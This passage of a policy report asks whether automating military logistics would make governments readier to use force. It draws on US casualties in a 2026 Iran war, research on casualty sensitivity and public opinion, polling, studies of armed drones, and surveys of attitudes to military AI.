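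| 3 | Air defence soldiers | Missile and drone attack, Jordan, 17 July |
| 1 | Air defence soldier | Detonation of a downed drone, Iraq, 19 July |
| 1 | Sailor in a bomb-disposal unit | Cause listed as pending |
| 1 | Soldier identified in September | Not enemy action |
| 2 | Airmen | One illness, one death under investigation, October |

Information about the jobs of the first 18 dead counted comes mainly from FOX 9's *Remembering the 18 US service members who have been killed* (2026). That page lists the supply specialist, Sergeant Benjamin Pennington, among the dead in Kuwait, but ABC57's *Seventh US service member killed in Iran war is identified* confirms that he was injured in Saudi Arabia. *Nation's leaders honor the fallen during dignified transfer* (Vergun, 2026) gives the official account of the four July deaths in air defence units. *Army identifies 19th US service member to die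 amid Iran war* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the September death, and *Iran war death toll rises to 23 following 2 noncombat deaths* (Slayton, 2026) describes the later additions to the count.

The Americans killed in this war were largely people who supply and protect the fighting force. At least 14 of the 23 held support jobs, counting the tanker crew as transport. None of those whose work is clear was an infantry soldier, a tank crew member or a strike aircraft pilot.

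The largest loss to enemy fire came on the war's second day, when a drone hit an operations centre at Port Shuaiba, an industrial port in Kuwait, and killed six Army reservists. They belonged to the 103rd Sustainment Command, a headquarters from Iowa that provides food, fuel, water, ammunition and transport (Fingerhut and Boone 2026, *Pentagon identifies 4 of 6 U.S. soldiers killed in Iran war*). Logistics staff had moved to the operations centre, which was makeshift and poorly protected, from a larger base, Camp Arifjan, in preparation for the war. Air defences missed the drone and no siren sounded. President Trump said afterwards that there would probably be more deaths before the war ended.

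The official count also has gaps. The Intercept (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon's list left out the signals officer, Major Sorffly Davius, although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had honoured him among the war's fallen. In October the Pentagon added a soldier who had suffered a medical emergency in the spring, almost certainly Davius. Support troops also die from illness and accidents, and these deaths are easier to leave out of a war's toll than deaths from missiles. The Pentagon also lists 865 people wounded by enemy fire, more than half of them since 7 July. Press coverage gives few of their jobs, so it is unclear how many were support troops.

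### Which of those deaths automation could have prevented

No published account of the 23 deaths describes one in a supply convoy, so driverless trucks would probably have prevented none of them. Having fewer staff in the region might have saved some of the six people killed at Port Shuaiba. Much of a logistics headquarters' work is tracking stocks, scheduling transport and writing plans, which software can speed up and people can often do from another continent.

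If SCSP's figure of 45 percent for a logistician's exposed workload had meant 45 percent fewer people in the building, a drone hitting the same room would have killed about three people instead of six. Automation would therefore have saved about three lives at most. The actual number would almost certainly have been lower, partly because only one of the dead was a logistics specialist and one a mechanic, while three worked in communications or data. A headquarters that relies more on software needs communications and data staff at least as much as before.

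Even without AI, the Army could have kept more of the headquarters staff in Iowa, working over ordinary networks, or put the staff in a better shelter. Automation makes it easier to keep staff at home because a smaller forward team can do more, but a commander still has to choose to do so and trust the connection home.

For the other deaths, the answer depends on the machine:

- **The tanker crew.** An uncrewed tanker would have had no crew to lose. The US Navy is developing one, the MQ-25, for aircraft carriers, but it delivers far less fuel than the KC-135 that crashed. Slayton describes the accident as a collision between two tankers. Better scheduling software might have kept them apart, though that depends on why they collided.
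- **The helicopter pilot.** The MH-60S is a naval relative of the Army's Black Hawk, on which sensors have caught a failing gearbox in time. Such a warning could have helped if a part failed. The Navy said at first only that it had no sign of hostile action.
- **The soldier in Iraq.** Sergeant Michael Swinton died during a controlled detonation of a downed drone, and the Pentagon's Defense Casualty Analysis System (2026) classes the death as hostile. Bomb-disposal units already use robots to approach explosives. One might have kept him at a distance, depending on how the accident happened.
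- **The air defence soldiers in Jordan.** Supply or planning software would not have replaced them. Fewer people could operate a more automated missile battery, but that would be automating a weapon.
- **The supply specialist in Saudi Arabia.** Software could take over some of a supply sergeant's records, but someone still has to hand out and look after the equipment. He might have deployed anyway.
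- **The deaths from illness.** A smaller force has fewer people who can fall ill far from home, but some of them would have fallen ill anywhere.

Uncrewed tankers could therefore have saved as many lives as removing everyone from the headquarters at Port Shuaiba, but they are much less like the clerical and planning tools that American forces are now adopting. An estimate of how many lives "AI in logistics" would save depends heavily on whether it includes self-flying aircraft.

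### Bases within range

All 11 deaths from enemy action happened outside Iran, in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Iraq. CENTCOM (2026), the American military command for the Middle East, reported an attack with ballistic missiles and drones in Jordan, which is separated from Iran by the whole width of Iraq. In earlier wars, supply officers could usually expect to be safer the farther their headquarters was from the front. Long-range drones and missiles have weakened that rule, because a headquarters, a fuel depot or a parked aircraft stays in one place long enough for an enemy to find it.

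The number of support staff at forward bases matters more now than it did when the main danger was on the roads. A planner who never drives anywhere can be at as much risk as a truck driver. Moving that planner's work to the United States takes a person out of range of Iran's weapons, even if the Army employs as many planners as before. Against an adversary with longer-range weapons, the safe distance would be greater and the gain smaller.

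Fewer support staff could also mean fewer people sent to protect them. The three soldiers who died in Jordan belonged to units that defend bases against air attack. The Army could send fewer of these units only if it closed a base or merged it with another, because a base that keeps its aircraft still needs air defences, however few clerks work there.

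## How military deaths affect public support for war

Preventing deaths among support troops can change a decision to use force only if those deaths would have hurt leaders politically at home. Since the Vietnam War, political scientists have studied how American voters respond to war deaths. They still disagree, and their theories lead to quite different estimates of what automating support work would change.

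### Counting the dead

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, compared polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars with American casualties. Pollsters had regularly asked whether sending troops was a mistake, and he treated the share who answered no as support for the war. In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) he showed that support in both wars fell with the logarithm of total casualties, counting dead and wounded together. A base-10 logarithm rises by one each time a number grows tenfold, and each tenfold rise in casualties took about 15 percentage points off support. As a formula:

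support lost = 15 × log₁₀(casualties now ÷ casualties earlier)

| Casualties rise from | To | Support falls by | New casualties per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 15 points | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 15 points | 600 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 15 points | 6,000 |

Early casualties cause most of the decline in public support for a war. Mueller (2005) explains in *The Iraq Syndrome* that reluctant supporters give up quickly, leaving more committed supporters who are slow to change their minds.

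The formula implies that automating supply would barely change public support for a war. Resupply missions accounted for about 10 to 12 percent of Army casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. If machines had prevented all of them, support would have been less than one percentage point higher at any stage of the war. Halving all casualties would have raised support by about 4.5 points. The effect on how long a war keeps majority support is somewhat larger. At a steady casualty rate, a war that would have lost majority support after 36 months would lose it after about 41 if casualties were 12 percent lower.

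Support for a war also depends heavily on its starting level, which the formula doesn't explain. By early 2005, about 1,500 Americans had died in combat in Iraq, and over half the public called the war a mistake. Vietnam reached that point around the Tet offensive of 1968, a surprise attack by communist forces across South Vietnam, when nearly 20,000 had died. Under the 15-point rule, the additional deaths in Vietnam should have lowered support by about 17 points. Mueller thinks Americans saw less at stake in Iraq, especially after the reported weapons of mass destruction were not found.

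The effect of deaths is also hard to separate from the effect of time, because total casualties, a war's length and its financial cost can only increase. If support fell partly because people were tired of the war, a curve fitted to casualties would look much the same, but preventing casualties would preserve even less support than the formula implies.

### Expecting to win

In *Success Matters*, an article on the Iraq war, Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue instead that people's tolerance for deaths depends on whether they think the war was right and whether they expect it to succeed. They compared President Bush's approval ratings with the death toll, and in separate surveys asked people how many deaths they would accept. People who expected success said they would accept more.

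Vietnam partly fits this account. Just before the Tet Offensive, a clear majority still wanted to continue or escalate the war although more than 10,000 Americans had died, according to an article on the History News Network. The press then portrayed the offensive as a major defeat, and Gelpi and Feaver calculate that casualties after it affected support three times as much as earlier ones.

Mueller is not convinced, pointing out that Americans have accepted defeats quite calmly. After a bomb killed 241 Americans in Lebanon, the public supported President Reagan's decision to withdraw, and Reagan easily won re-election in 1984. Good news from Iraq, such as the capture of Saddam Hussein, raised support for the war only temporarily.

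Surveys also have trouble showing whether expecting success leads people to support a war or the reverse. Someone who likes a war, or the president who started it, has reason to tell a pollster that it will succeed, so expected success may be partly a result of support.

If Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler are right that people tolerate more deaths when they see a campaign going well, automating support could affect public opinion without saving any lives, because better supply and maintenance might help the campaign succeed. This would mostly help a leader continue a war, since few voters judge in advance how good the logistics will be.

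### Recent, local and unequal losses

Scott Gartner, another political scientist, doubts that people keep a running total of deaths. He and Gary Segura argued in *War, Casualties, and Public Opinion* (1998) that recent deaths affect opinion most when losses are climbing quickly. In *All Politics Are Local* (1997), an article on Vietnam, Gartner, Segura and Michael Wilkening compared people's opinions with the deaths of soldiers from their area and found that local losses turned people against the war.

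On this account, support troops' deaths affect public support more than their share of total deaths suggests. Army Reserve units, which mostly do support work, recruit from the region around them. When a drone strike in Kuwait killed six members of an Iowa-based logistics headquarters, the loss was small for the country but large for the unit's home region. Automating reserve units' work could therefore reduce the concentrated local grief a government faces, even if the national death toll hardly changed. Steady, scattered deaths from accidents and illness would probably affect public support less.

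In *The Casualty Gap* (2010), Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen matched the home towns of the American war dead with census data and found that since the Korean War, poorer and less educated communities have lost more than their share. In later experiments, Americans who learned of this inequality were willing to accept fewer casualties. Most voters don't know about it, so leaders face less public opposition to war than they otherwise would.

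Automating support would not necessarily narrow the gap. Part of it exists because the armed forces are more likely to assign lower-scoring recruits to combat. If the number of drivers and clerks falls while the infantry stays the same size, a larger share of the dead will be infantry.

### Conscription

In *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky tested whether a draft makes people less willing to go to war. They described a possible war to samples of Americans and randomly varied whether the country would use conscripts. Support was lower with a draft in several versions of the experiment. The main reason was self-interest, since people objected to a war that they or their families might have to fight.

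A volunteer army avoids much of the public opposition that a draft creates, even without automation. But a long war against a strong enemy could need more people than will volunteer, and most of them would do support work. If automating that work let a government fight without a draft, avoiding the draft could affect public support more than the deaths prevented by automation. Avoiding a call-up of reservists could have a similar but weaker effect.

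Conscription may affect the decision to start a war more than the decision to continue it. Mueller found that public support for the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq fell as casualties rose, whether the soldiers were draftees, volunteers or reservists.

### When equipment replaces soldiers

Jonathan Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* (2014) offers the theory most relevant to automated support, because it considers who pays for a war as well as who dies in it. Caverley argues that, because incomes are unequal, a middle-income voter pays less than an average share of taxes, while a war fought with many soldiers takes people from ordinary families. If the government buys equipment to replace soldiers, much of the cost moves to richer taxpayers. The middle-income voter then pays less for the benefits of military force, and so should favour a bigger military and its use over smaller stakes.

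Caverley also expects voters to prefer equipment even where soldiers would work better. He argues that the Johnson administration relied on firepower in Vietnam partly because voters would not have accepted the additional troops needed to control the villages.

On this theory, automating support lowers the threshold for using force even if it saves no lives, because tax-funded machines take over work that people would have done. Support roles employ most people in uniform, so they offer the most room for this substitution. The argument depends on the rich paying for the machines. If a government borrows to buy them and later cuts services or raises sales taxes, the middle voter may get no discount, but may not notice until after the war.

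### What leaders fear

Leaders may fear military deaths more than voters do. In a late-1990s survey reported by the History News Network, 78 percent of the American officers and nearly the same share of civilian leaders agreed that the public will rarely tolerate large numbers of casualties. General Hugh Shelton, then the country's most senior officer, spoke of a "Dover test" of whether the public was ready to see coffins arrive at Dover Air Force Base.

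Feaver and Gelpi asked the same groups, and a sample of the public, how many American deaths would be acceptable to bring democracy to Congo. Officers' answers averaged 284, civilian leaders' 484, and the public's 6,861. Mueller finds the public's figure hard to believe. A few people who name huge numbers can raise an average, and respondents risk nothing when the war is imaginary. Other polls show that the public does care about American deaths. In 1988, according to Mueller (2000), 86 percent of Americans called the number of American lives that might be lost a "very important" factor in deciding whether to use force.

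Automation could still affect decisions to use force more than public opinion research suggests, because presidents act on how they expect voters to react. If a president believes that a few dozen dead drivers would ruin him politically, he will find a plan without drivers much more attractive, whether or not voters would have punished him.

### Polls on the Iran war

Public support for the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is hard to explain with any theory that links support to military deaths. American losses were low, and most of the dead whose jobs are known did support work, but public support was low from the beginning.

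| Poll | Question | For | Against | Official US deaths at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland, 5–9 February | Back a possible war | 21% | – | 0 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, first days of the war | Approve of the strikes | 27% | 43% | none announced |
| Marist, 2–4 March | Support military action | 44% | 56% | 6 |
| Washington Post/ABC/Ipsos, late April | Right decision or a mistake | 36% | 61% | 13 |
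| Gallup, 1–15 June | Approve of military action | 34% | – | 13 |
| Chicago Council, 10–21 July | Worth the costs | 31% | 68% | 14, rising to 18 |

The poll questions differ, so the rows don't form a trend. In the first days of the war, support ranged from 27 percent in a Reuters/Ipsos poll to 50 percent in a Fox News poll. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is low partly because about 30 percent of respondents were undecided. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026) reviewed the polls of the first two months in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* and noticed that questions using the word "war" drew less support than those using "military action".

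Polls on the Iran war, however they word the question, don't show the surge of approval that presidents often get when fighting starts, and that Mueller saw before both wars with Iraq. *Approval of Iran War in Historical Context* (Hogenboom-Jones) reports that Gallup measured 76 percent approval at the start of the 2003 Iraq war. Responsible Statecraft's *The Iran war is the most unpopular major conflict in US history* compares 153 surveys from seven wars and finds that only the Iran war began with more opponents than supporters. By June it was less popular than Vietnam had been at the end, by 32 points to 31. That one-point difference means little, because the Vietnam polls asked whether the war was a mistake and the Iran polls asked whether people supported it.

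The first deaths had no clear effect on support for the war. KSL's *Just 1 in 4 Americans say they back US strikes on Iran* reports that the Reuters/Ipsos poll closed before the military announced any deaths, so they can't explain why only 27 percent backed the strikes. Marist interviewed people just after the drone strike in Kuwait, and Loffman's (2026) *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* reports that support had stayed about level since January. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42 percent of Republicans said they would be less likely to support the campaign if American troops were killed or injured. After troops were killed, 79 percent of Republicans still called the war the right decision in late April, which suggests that people are poor at predicting how they will react to deaths.

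Support then kept falling while the official death count stayed at 13 from mid-March until July. In YouGov's polls, support for "the war" fell from 34 percent in early April to 31 percent two weeks later and 28 percent in June. Mueller's formula predicts no change in support when casualties don't rise, so something else must have driven the decline.

Later deaths may have mattered more. Ramsay and Gallagher date a new drop in President Trump's approval to late July, after heavier strikes by both sides and several American deaths. This fits Gartner's emphasis on recent losses, but the fighting had also resumed and was threatening oil supplies again.

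According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poll*, 13 troops had died in the Iran war by the time about 60 percent of Americans called it a mistake, compared with 2,402 in Iraq and more than 50,000 in Vietnam. Under Mueller's formula, the difference in deaths between the Iran and Iraq wars would correspond to a difference of about 34 points in support, if the number of wounded rose in proportion to the number of dead. The Iran war began with roughly that much less support, at 40 percent in an early March Quinnipiac University poll, compared with 76 percent for Iraq.

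### What else people weighed

In July, 69 percent of Americans thought that Trump had not clearly explained the goals of the Iran war (Erickson and Lange, *Just one in three Americans back Iran war*, 2026). About a third of the people surveyed for the Institute for Global Affairs' *How Americans View the Iran War* (2026) thought that none of the stated goals justified attacking Iran. In a CNN poll at the start of the war, only 27 percent thought the United States had tried hard enough at diplomacy first.

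Doubts about success also became widespread, but later. In a mid-March Pew Research Center poll, 54 percent thought the war was going at least somewhat well, yet 59 percent called it the wrong decision, so many people opposed a war they thought was going tolerably. By May, fewer than one in six thought the United States was winning or had won, according to Brookings' *Most Americans say the Iran war is bad for America* (2026). Both of the beliefs in *Success Matters* were by then reducing support for the war, but the belief that it was wrong had been widespread from the beginning.

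Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and fuel prices rose. AP-NORC's *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who called the cost of gas a major source of stress rose from 27 percent in February to 40 percent in July. In the poll by the Institute for Global Affairs, 79 percent thought the war had affected the cost of living. An early poll cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Americans Are Skeptical About Operation Epic Fury* (2026) found that 18 percent of voters wanted to continue operations whatever happened to gas prices. But prices can't explain the initial opposition, because only 21 percent had backed a war three weeks before it began.

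Party affiliation mattered more than any of these factors. In Gallup's June poll, 79 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats approved of the military action. When voters are this divided by party, a death toll can change few minds in either direction.

Fuel prices are also a problem for Caverley's theory. The United States fought mainly with aircraft, ships and missiles, which should have kept the war inexpensive for the middle voter. That voter still paid through higher petrol prices, which do not take a larger share of income from the rich. An adversary that can raise fuel prices can therefore offset the middle voter's savings from this way of fighting.

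The polls do support Caverley on the kind of force people prefer. In November, 55 percent favoured expanding air and naval operations without ground troops, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026), while 45 percent favoured sending a limited ground force and 34 percent a large one. Among people who disapproved of the military action so far, 34 percent still favoured expanding it from the air and sea.

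This survey found more support for the war than most. In an AP-NORC poll in March, only a third favoured airstrikes on military targets and 12 percent favoured ground troops, the same order of preference. That order doesn't show that Caverley's reason is right, because people who simply fear American deaths would answer the same way. A proper test would compare richer and poorer voters. Age gives a partial check on self-interest. Oddly, 39 percent of adults under 30 backed a large ground war, against 20 percent of those 65 and over. With a volunteer force, young people can apparently support a war without expecting to fight in it.

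The preference for air power also limits how much automating support roles could help a leader win public backing for a war. In the spring polls, 60 to 78 percent of respondents opposed sending ground troops into Iran, and Trump said he would not commit them. Opponents objected to sending the infantry and armour that would do the fighting, so a promise that robots would drive the fuel trucks would probably not have won many of them over.

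### Going to war without public support

Low public support did not stop Trump from attacking Iran. About one in five Americans wanted the attack when he ordered it, and approval in most polls stayed below 40 percent afterwards. Defense News' *Just one in three Americans backs Iran war* reports that a White House spokeswoman said he would not make decisions based on "fluid opinion polls". When Iranian leaders seemed to be waiting for the midterm elections to weaken him, he told his cabinet, "I don't care about the midterms", according to Lindsay's *Trump Says He’s Not Watching the Clock on Iran—but Voters Are*.

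Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November, and RealClearPolitics counts the war among the causes. Brookings suggests that the war's unpopularity may also have been one reason why, in the spring, the administration and Iran both seemed to prefer extending a shaky truce to settling their disputes. If so, voters had more influence over how the war continued than over whether it began.

Expected deaths may still have influenced the decision to attack. A president who expected thousands of American deaths might never have attacked with only 21 percent support. If so, the Iran war is an example of a lower threshold for using force, in which a government attacked without trying to win over the public because it expected few deaths. But that expectation would have come from fighting at long range with aircraft and missiles, and had little to do with clerical bots or maintenance software.

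Public support for military action can depend heavily on how long it lasts. When American aircraft briefly bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, 60 percent of Americans approved, according to FDD's *New Survey Reveals 60 Percent of Americans Approved of U.S. Strikes* (2025). In the same survey series, approval of the 2026 military action fell from 54 percent in June to 45 percent in November. Few Americans died in either operation, but voters turned against the longer one. Automating support roles makes it easier to keep fighting, so it could lead a government into the kind of long war that voters dislike.

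### Governments that do not face elections

Nearly all of this research concerns the United States, and much of it doesn't apply to governments that don't risk losing office in an election. An article from the Cato Institute applies the American pattern to Russia's war in Ukraine and predicts that Russian support will fall sharply at first and then slowly as deaths increase. Even if opinion follows that curve, people who may be punished for opposing a war won't tell pollsters they oppose it, and they can't vote to end it.

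Such governments still need soldiers. When Russia called up about 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of men left the country, and the government turned to recruiting volunteers with large payments. Machines that do support work are valuable to a government in that position mainly because they delay the next call-up. Horowitz and Levendusky's finding about conscription may therefore apply to these governments better than Mueller's formula does, though their experiments were on Americans.

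## What armed drones did to decisions to use force

Research on voters and war deaths gives only indirect evidence about machines, because people did most of the fighting in the wars it covers. Armed drones provide more direct evidence. They are uncrewed aircraft that carry missiles, and their pilots may sit thousands of miles from the target. The United States has used them since 2001, and they are the best-studied case of a country taking its own people out of danger.

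Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) describes an early sign that losing a drone matters less politically than losing a pilot. In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American fighter pilot, Scott O'Grady, who hid for six days before his rescue. The search became a major news story and fed fears that losing a single American could turn the public against a mission. That August, the United States lost a Predator, then an unarmed surveillance drone, over Bosnia, and the loss attracted much less attention.

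### Strike counts

Drones played a small part in the early months of the war in Afghanistan. They fired about 40 missiles in October and November 2001, while crewed aircraft carried out more than 6,500 strikes. The numbers grew later, and mostly in Pakistan, where the United States was not officially at war. Walsh and Schulzke give these counts, with a range where they report two figures:

| Year | US drone strikes in Pakistan |
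|---|---|
| 2006 | 2 |
| 2007 | 4 |
| 2008 | 34–36 |
| 2009 | 53–54 |
| 2010 | 119–122 |
| 2011 | 73 |
| 2012 | 48 |

The first drone strike in Yemen came in 2002, and strikes there peaked at about 41 in 2012. When Walsh and Schulzke wrote, the total was between 107 and 127. Somalia had 15 to 19 strikes between June 2011 and 2016, about five of them in the first half of 2016. In Libya, drones carried out 145 strikes in six months of 2011, during a campaign that the Obama administration said did not amount to hostilities under American law.

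The timing of the strikes in Pakistan doesn't fit well with the idea that a cheap weapon leads to more violence. Armed drones were available from 2001, but until 2008 the United States never used them in Pakistan more than four times a year. Strikes rose after the rules changed in early 2008. Before then, operators needed to locate a particular militant leader. Afterward, they could also attack groups of armed men who behaved like militants, as long as no civilians were nearby. The same kind of aircraft carried out about thirty times as many strikes in 2010 as in 2007.

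Rules don't explain everything either. The government tightened them in early 2012, but strikes had already fallen by more than a third in 2011.

Working out how many strikes drones caused requires knowing what the United States would have done without them. In one case the answer is fairly clear. In 2000 the CIA flew an unarmed Predator over Afghanistan to look for Osama bin Laden, planning to direct a cruise missile at him. The drone found a man who matched his description, but nobody gave the order to attack. A missile would have had to travel hundreds of miles, and the man might have moved before it arrived. The CIA then asked for permission to arm the Predator. An armed drone could have made this strike possible because it could wait above a target and fire at once. The lack of a pilot was not the advantage, since a cruise missile has no pilot either.

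Elsewhere, the alternative to drones would have been different. Pakistan's army had failed to take Waziristan on the ground before the first drone strike there in 2004, so without drones Pakistan might have tried again or left the militants alone. In Afghanistan, American forces were already at war, and crewed aircraft could have attacked many of the same targets. When the United States found bin Laden in 2011, it sent special forces to kill him even though it had armed drones.

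Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, thinks the rapid growth of the Pakistan campaign is arguably a case of lower costs widening the range of conflicts in which the United States considers force. He also notes that most strikes outside Afghanistan and Iraq were covert, so Congress, the courts and the press examined them less closely than ordinary military operations. Secrecy may therefore account for some of the effect that people attribute to the pilot's safety.

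### Survey experiments

Researchers can change the weapon in an experiment and keep everything else the same, which they cannot do with strike counts. Walsh and Schulzke wrote a mock news story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen from which militants planned to attack Americans. Each reader was randomly given a version in which the United States would attack with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. The drone story added that no American personnel would be at risk. The aircraft story said the militants were thought to have no weapons that could hit the planes. Readers rated the plan on a seven-point scale from definitely not attacking to definitely attacking.

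The researchers ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and on 1,202 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Many people supported the attack whichever version they read. In the representative sample, the odds of a higher rating were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones. For example, if 50 percent of those who read about drones had rated the attack above a certain point on the scale, about 42 percent of those who read about paratroopers would have. In the online sample, the odds were 35 to 37 percent lower.

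Participants supported drone attacks no more than attacks by crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that the public already considers air war safe, after decades in which enemies shot down few American pilots. Participants who read about drones expected fewer American casualties than other participants did, but they did not expect the attack to be more successful or to kill fewer civilians. This suggests that they preferred drones to paratroopers because drones put fewer soldiers in danger.

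Even this moderate effect may be overstated. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that leaders may choose drones for conflicts where ground troops would face especially high risks. People reading about an attack may therefore infer the kind of conflict from the choice of weapon. In three experiments, they led people to believe that the weather had determined whether the United States used drones or ground troops. Support for the attack was then the same for both.

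Another experiment, by Walsh and Schulzke, tested whether drones create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the consequences, as when an insured driver takes less care. If they do, people should support a drone strike even when there are good alternatives, since the strike puts none of their own soldiers at risk. Roughly 1,150 participants read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. Half read that the alternatives to American intervention were likely to work, and half that they were unlikely to work. Good alternatives made people 10 to 20 percent less likely to support the attack, and the reduction was similar for drones, crewed aircraft and ground troops.

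Walsh and Schulzke's experiment shows that Americans would rather have someone else fight if that is likely to work, and that drones don't change this. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that the public prefers nonviolent options even when drones are available, but the experiment doesn't quite show this. The alternatives it offered were dropping weapons to the Iraqi troops and flying in more of them, and neither was peaceful. The experiment also doesn't show whether drones make people less patient with diplomacy.

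Drones can also make people less tolerant of civilian deaths. In a further experiment by Walsh and Schulzke, participants who were told that the weapons in an attack were accurate were more disappointed by civilian deaths than those who read about less accurate weapons, although the number of deaths was the same. People also worried less about civilians when the attacking aircraft had a pilot aboard. A government that promises a precise war without casualties of its own may therefore face more criticism for the civilians it kills.

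### War games about a lost aircraft

Leaders also have to decide how to respond when an enemy destroys one of their machines. Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied this in *Wargame of Drones* using war games, in which people with relevant experience play out an invented crisis. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as a planning cell for a senior American commander and had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

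In the game, the United States supported an ally in a border dispute, and the ally's rival shot down an American reconnaissance plane over the ally's territory. Four teams learned that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. Three learned that it was an MC-12, a crewed plane used for similar missions, and that its four crew members had died.

None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights, a show of force or moving the flights farther from the border. The consensus on one of these teams was "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. An Army colonel on one of them said, "The gloves are off." Two of the three also sent forces across the border to recover the bodies.

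Seven teams are a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, random assignment would have put all three teams that chose strikes in the crewed group only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 military officers about a similar scenario, asking them to choose among five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so the presence of a pilot mattered as well as a pilot's death.

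Two real incidents in 2015 fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But the players in the war games were military planners, who don't have to answer to voters, and a president might respond differently.

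In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that this restraint has a drawback, because leaders who expect little retaliation may be readier to shoot down a rival's drones. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate, drawing on evidence that includes war games, survey experiments and cases of American and Israeli drone operations. The Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave there, reports that he describes the increase in conflicts as moral hazard, because leaders who don't endanger their own people start confrontations more readily.

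Drones would then lower the threshold for starting to use force and make widening a conflict less likely. The evidence for the effect on widening is stronger because the war games and the survey tested it directly.

### Violence in Pakistan

In *The drawbacks of drones*, Gartzke and Walsh (2022) found that drone strikes in Pakistan that killed militants led to more terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Critics had argued that the strikes killed civilians and so drove people to join militant groups, but Gartzke and Walsh found no discernible effect of civilian deaths on terrorism.

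Gartzke and Walsh argue that militants moved to the cities to escape the drones. There they were on unfamiliar ground and faced a stronger government presence, so they attacked civilians, who were easier targets. The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou had similarly predicted that enemies who can't reach soldiers would turn on civilians. If Gartzke and Walsh are right, American leaders faced little political pressure over the campaign partly because the harm fell on Pakistani civilians, who couldn't vote in American elections.

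Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore found a more favourable result in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*. They link the drone programme to about nine to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the area it covered, where there had been about 21 a month the year before. Casualties there fell by 51 to 86 a month, from about 100. Mir and Moore attribute much of this drop to militants changing their behaviour because they expected strikes, since the damage from the strikes themselves was too small to explain it.

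Both findings can be true. If drones drove militants out of the tribal areas, attacks there would fall while attacks in the cities rose. The findings are hard to prove, because the United States chose when and where to strike and was likely to strike where militants were already active.

These results matter for the decision to continue a campaign. A government that measures success only in the area under its drones will see violence falling and have reason to go on, even if the violence has just moved elsewhere. With no American pilots dying, there is also less pressure at home to check whether it has. The campaign in Pakistan began in 2004 and became the longest of its kind.

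### Public views of military AI

Armed drones are now only one of many machines in war. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked people in nine countries about a wider range of military uses of AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It did so in January 2026, before the war with Iran. Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were, on a scale from 1 to 7:

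| | AI advises | A person remains in control | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not lethal** | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| **Lethal** | Identifying targets for future airstrikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

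In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones and gave the lowest rating to the system that destroys enemy units by itself. That system's average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

People who thought AI was good for society were much more supportive of the military uses, by 0.45 points for each additional point on the scale of perceived benefits. People who were more willing to use military force in general were also more supportive, by 0.17 points for each point. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses, but it was associated with lower support for the fully autonomous weapon. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest some of them may see AI as powerful and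 not want their country to fall behind.

The survey measures approval of tools, so it can't show whether having the tools makes people more willing to fight. The link between this approval and general attitudes to force may only mean that people who accept war also accept the equipment for it. The survey suggests that automated support will meet little public resistance. People objected most to machines that kill without supervision, and repairing engines or ordering parts is further from that than any of the six uses they rated.

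### Do countries with autonomous weapons start more wars?

Writing on AI risk often repeats the claim that studies have found countries start conflicts more readily when they have autonomous systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a version of the underlying argument, that leaders find it easier to start a war when they can attack without endangering their own soldiers. It also warns that an accident in automated warfare could spiral out of control before people can intervene, a separate danger that doesn't depend on any leader being more willing to fight.

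The claim about leaders has weaker support than the word "studies" suggests. Walsh and Schulzke examined the same claim about drones and found that its supporters relied mainly on research about casualties. Some of that research was older than armed drones, and some did not distinguish drones from other kinds of attack.

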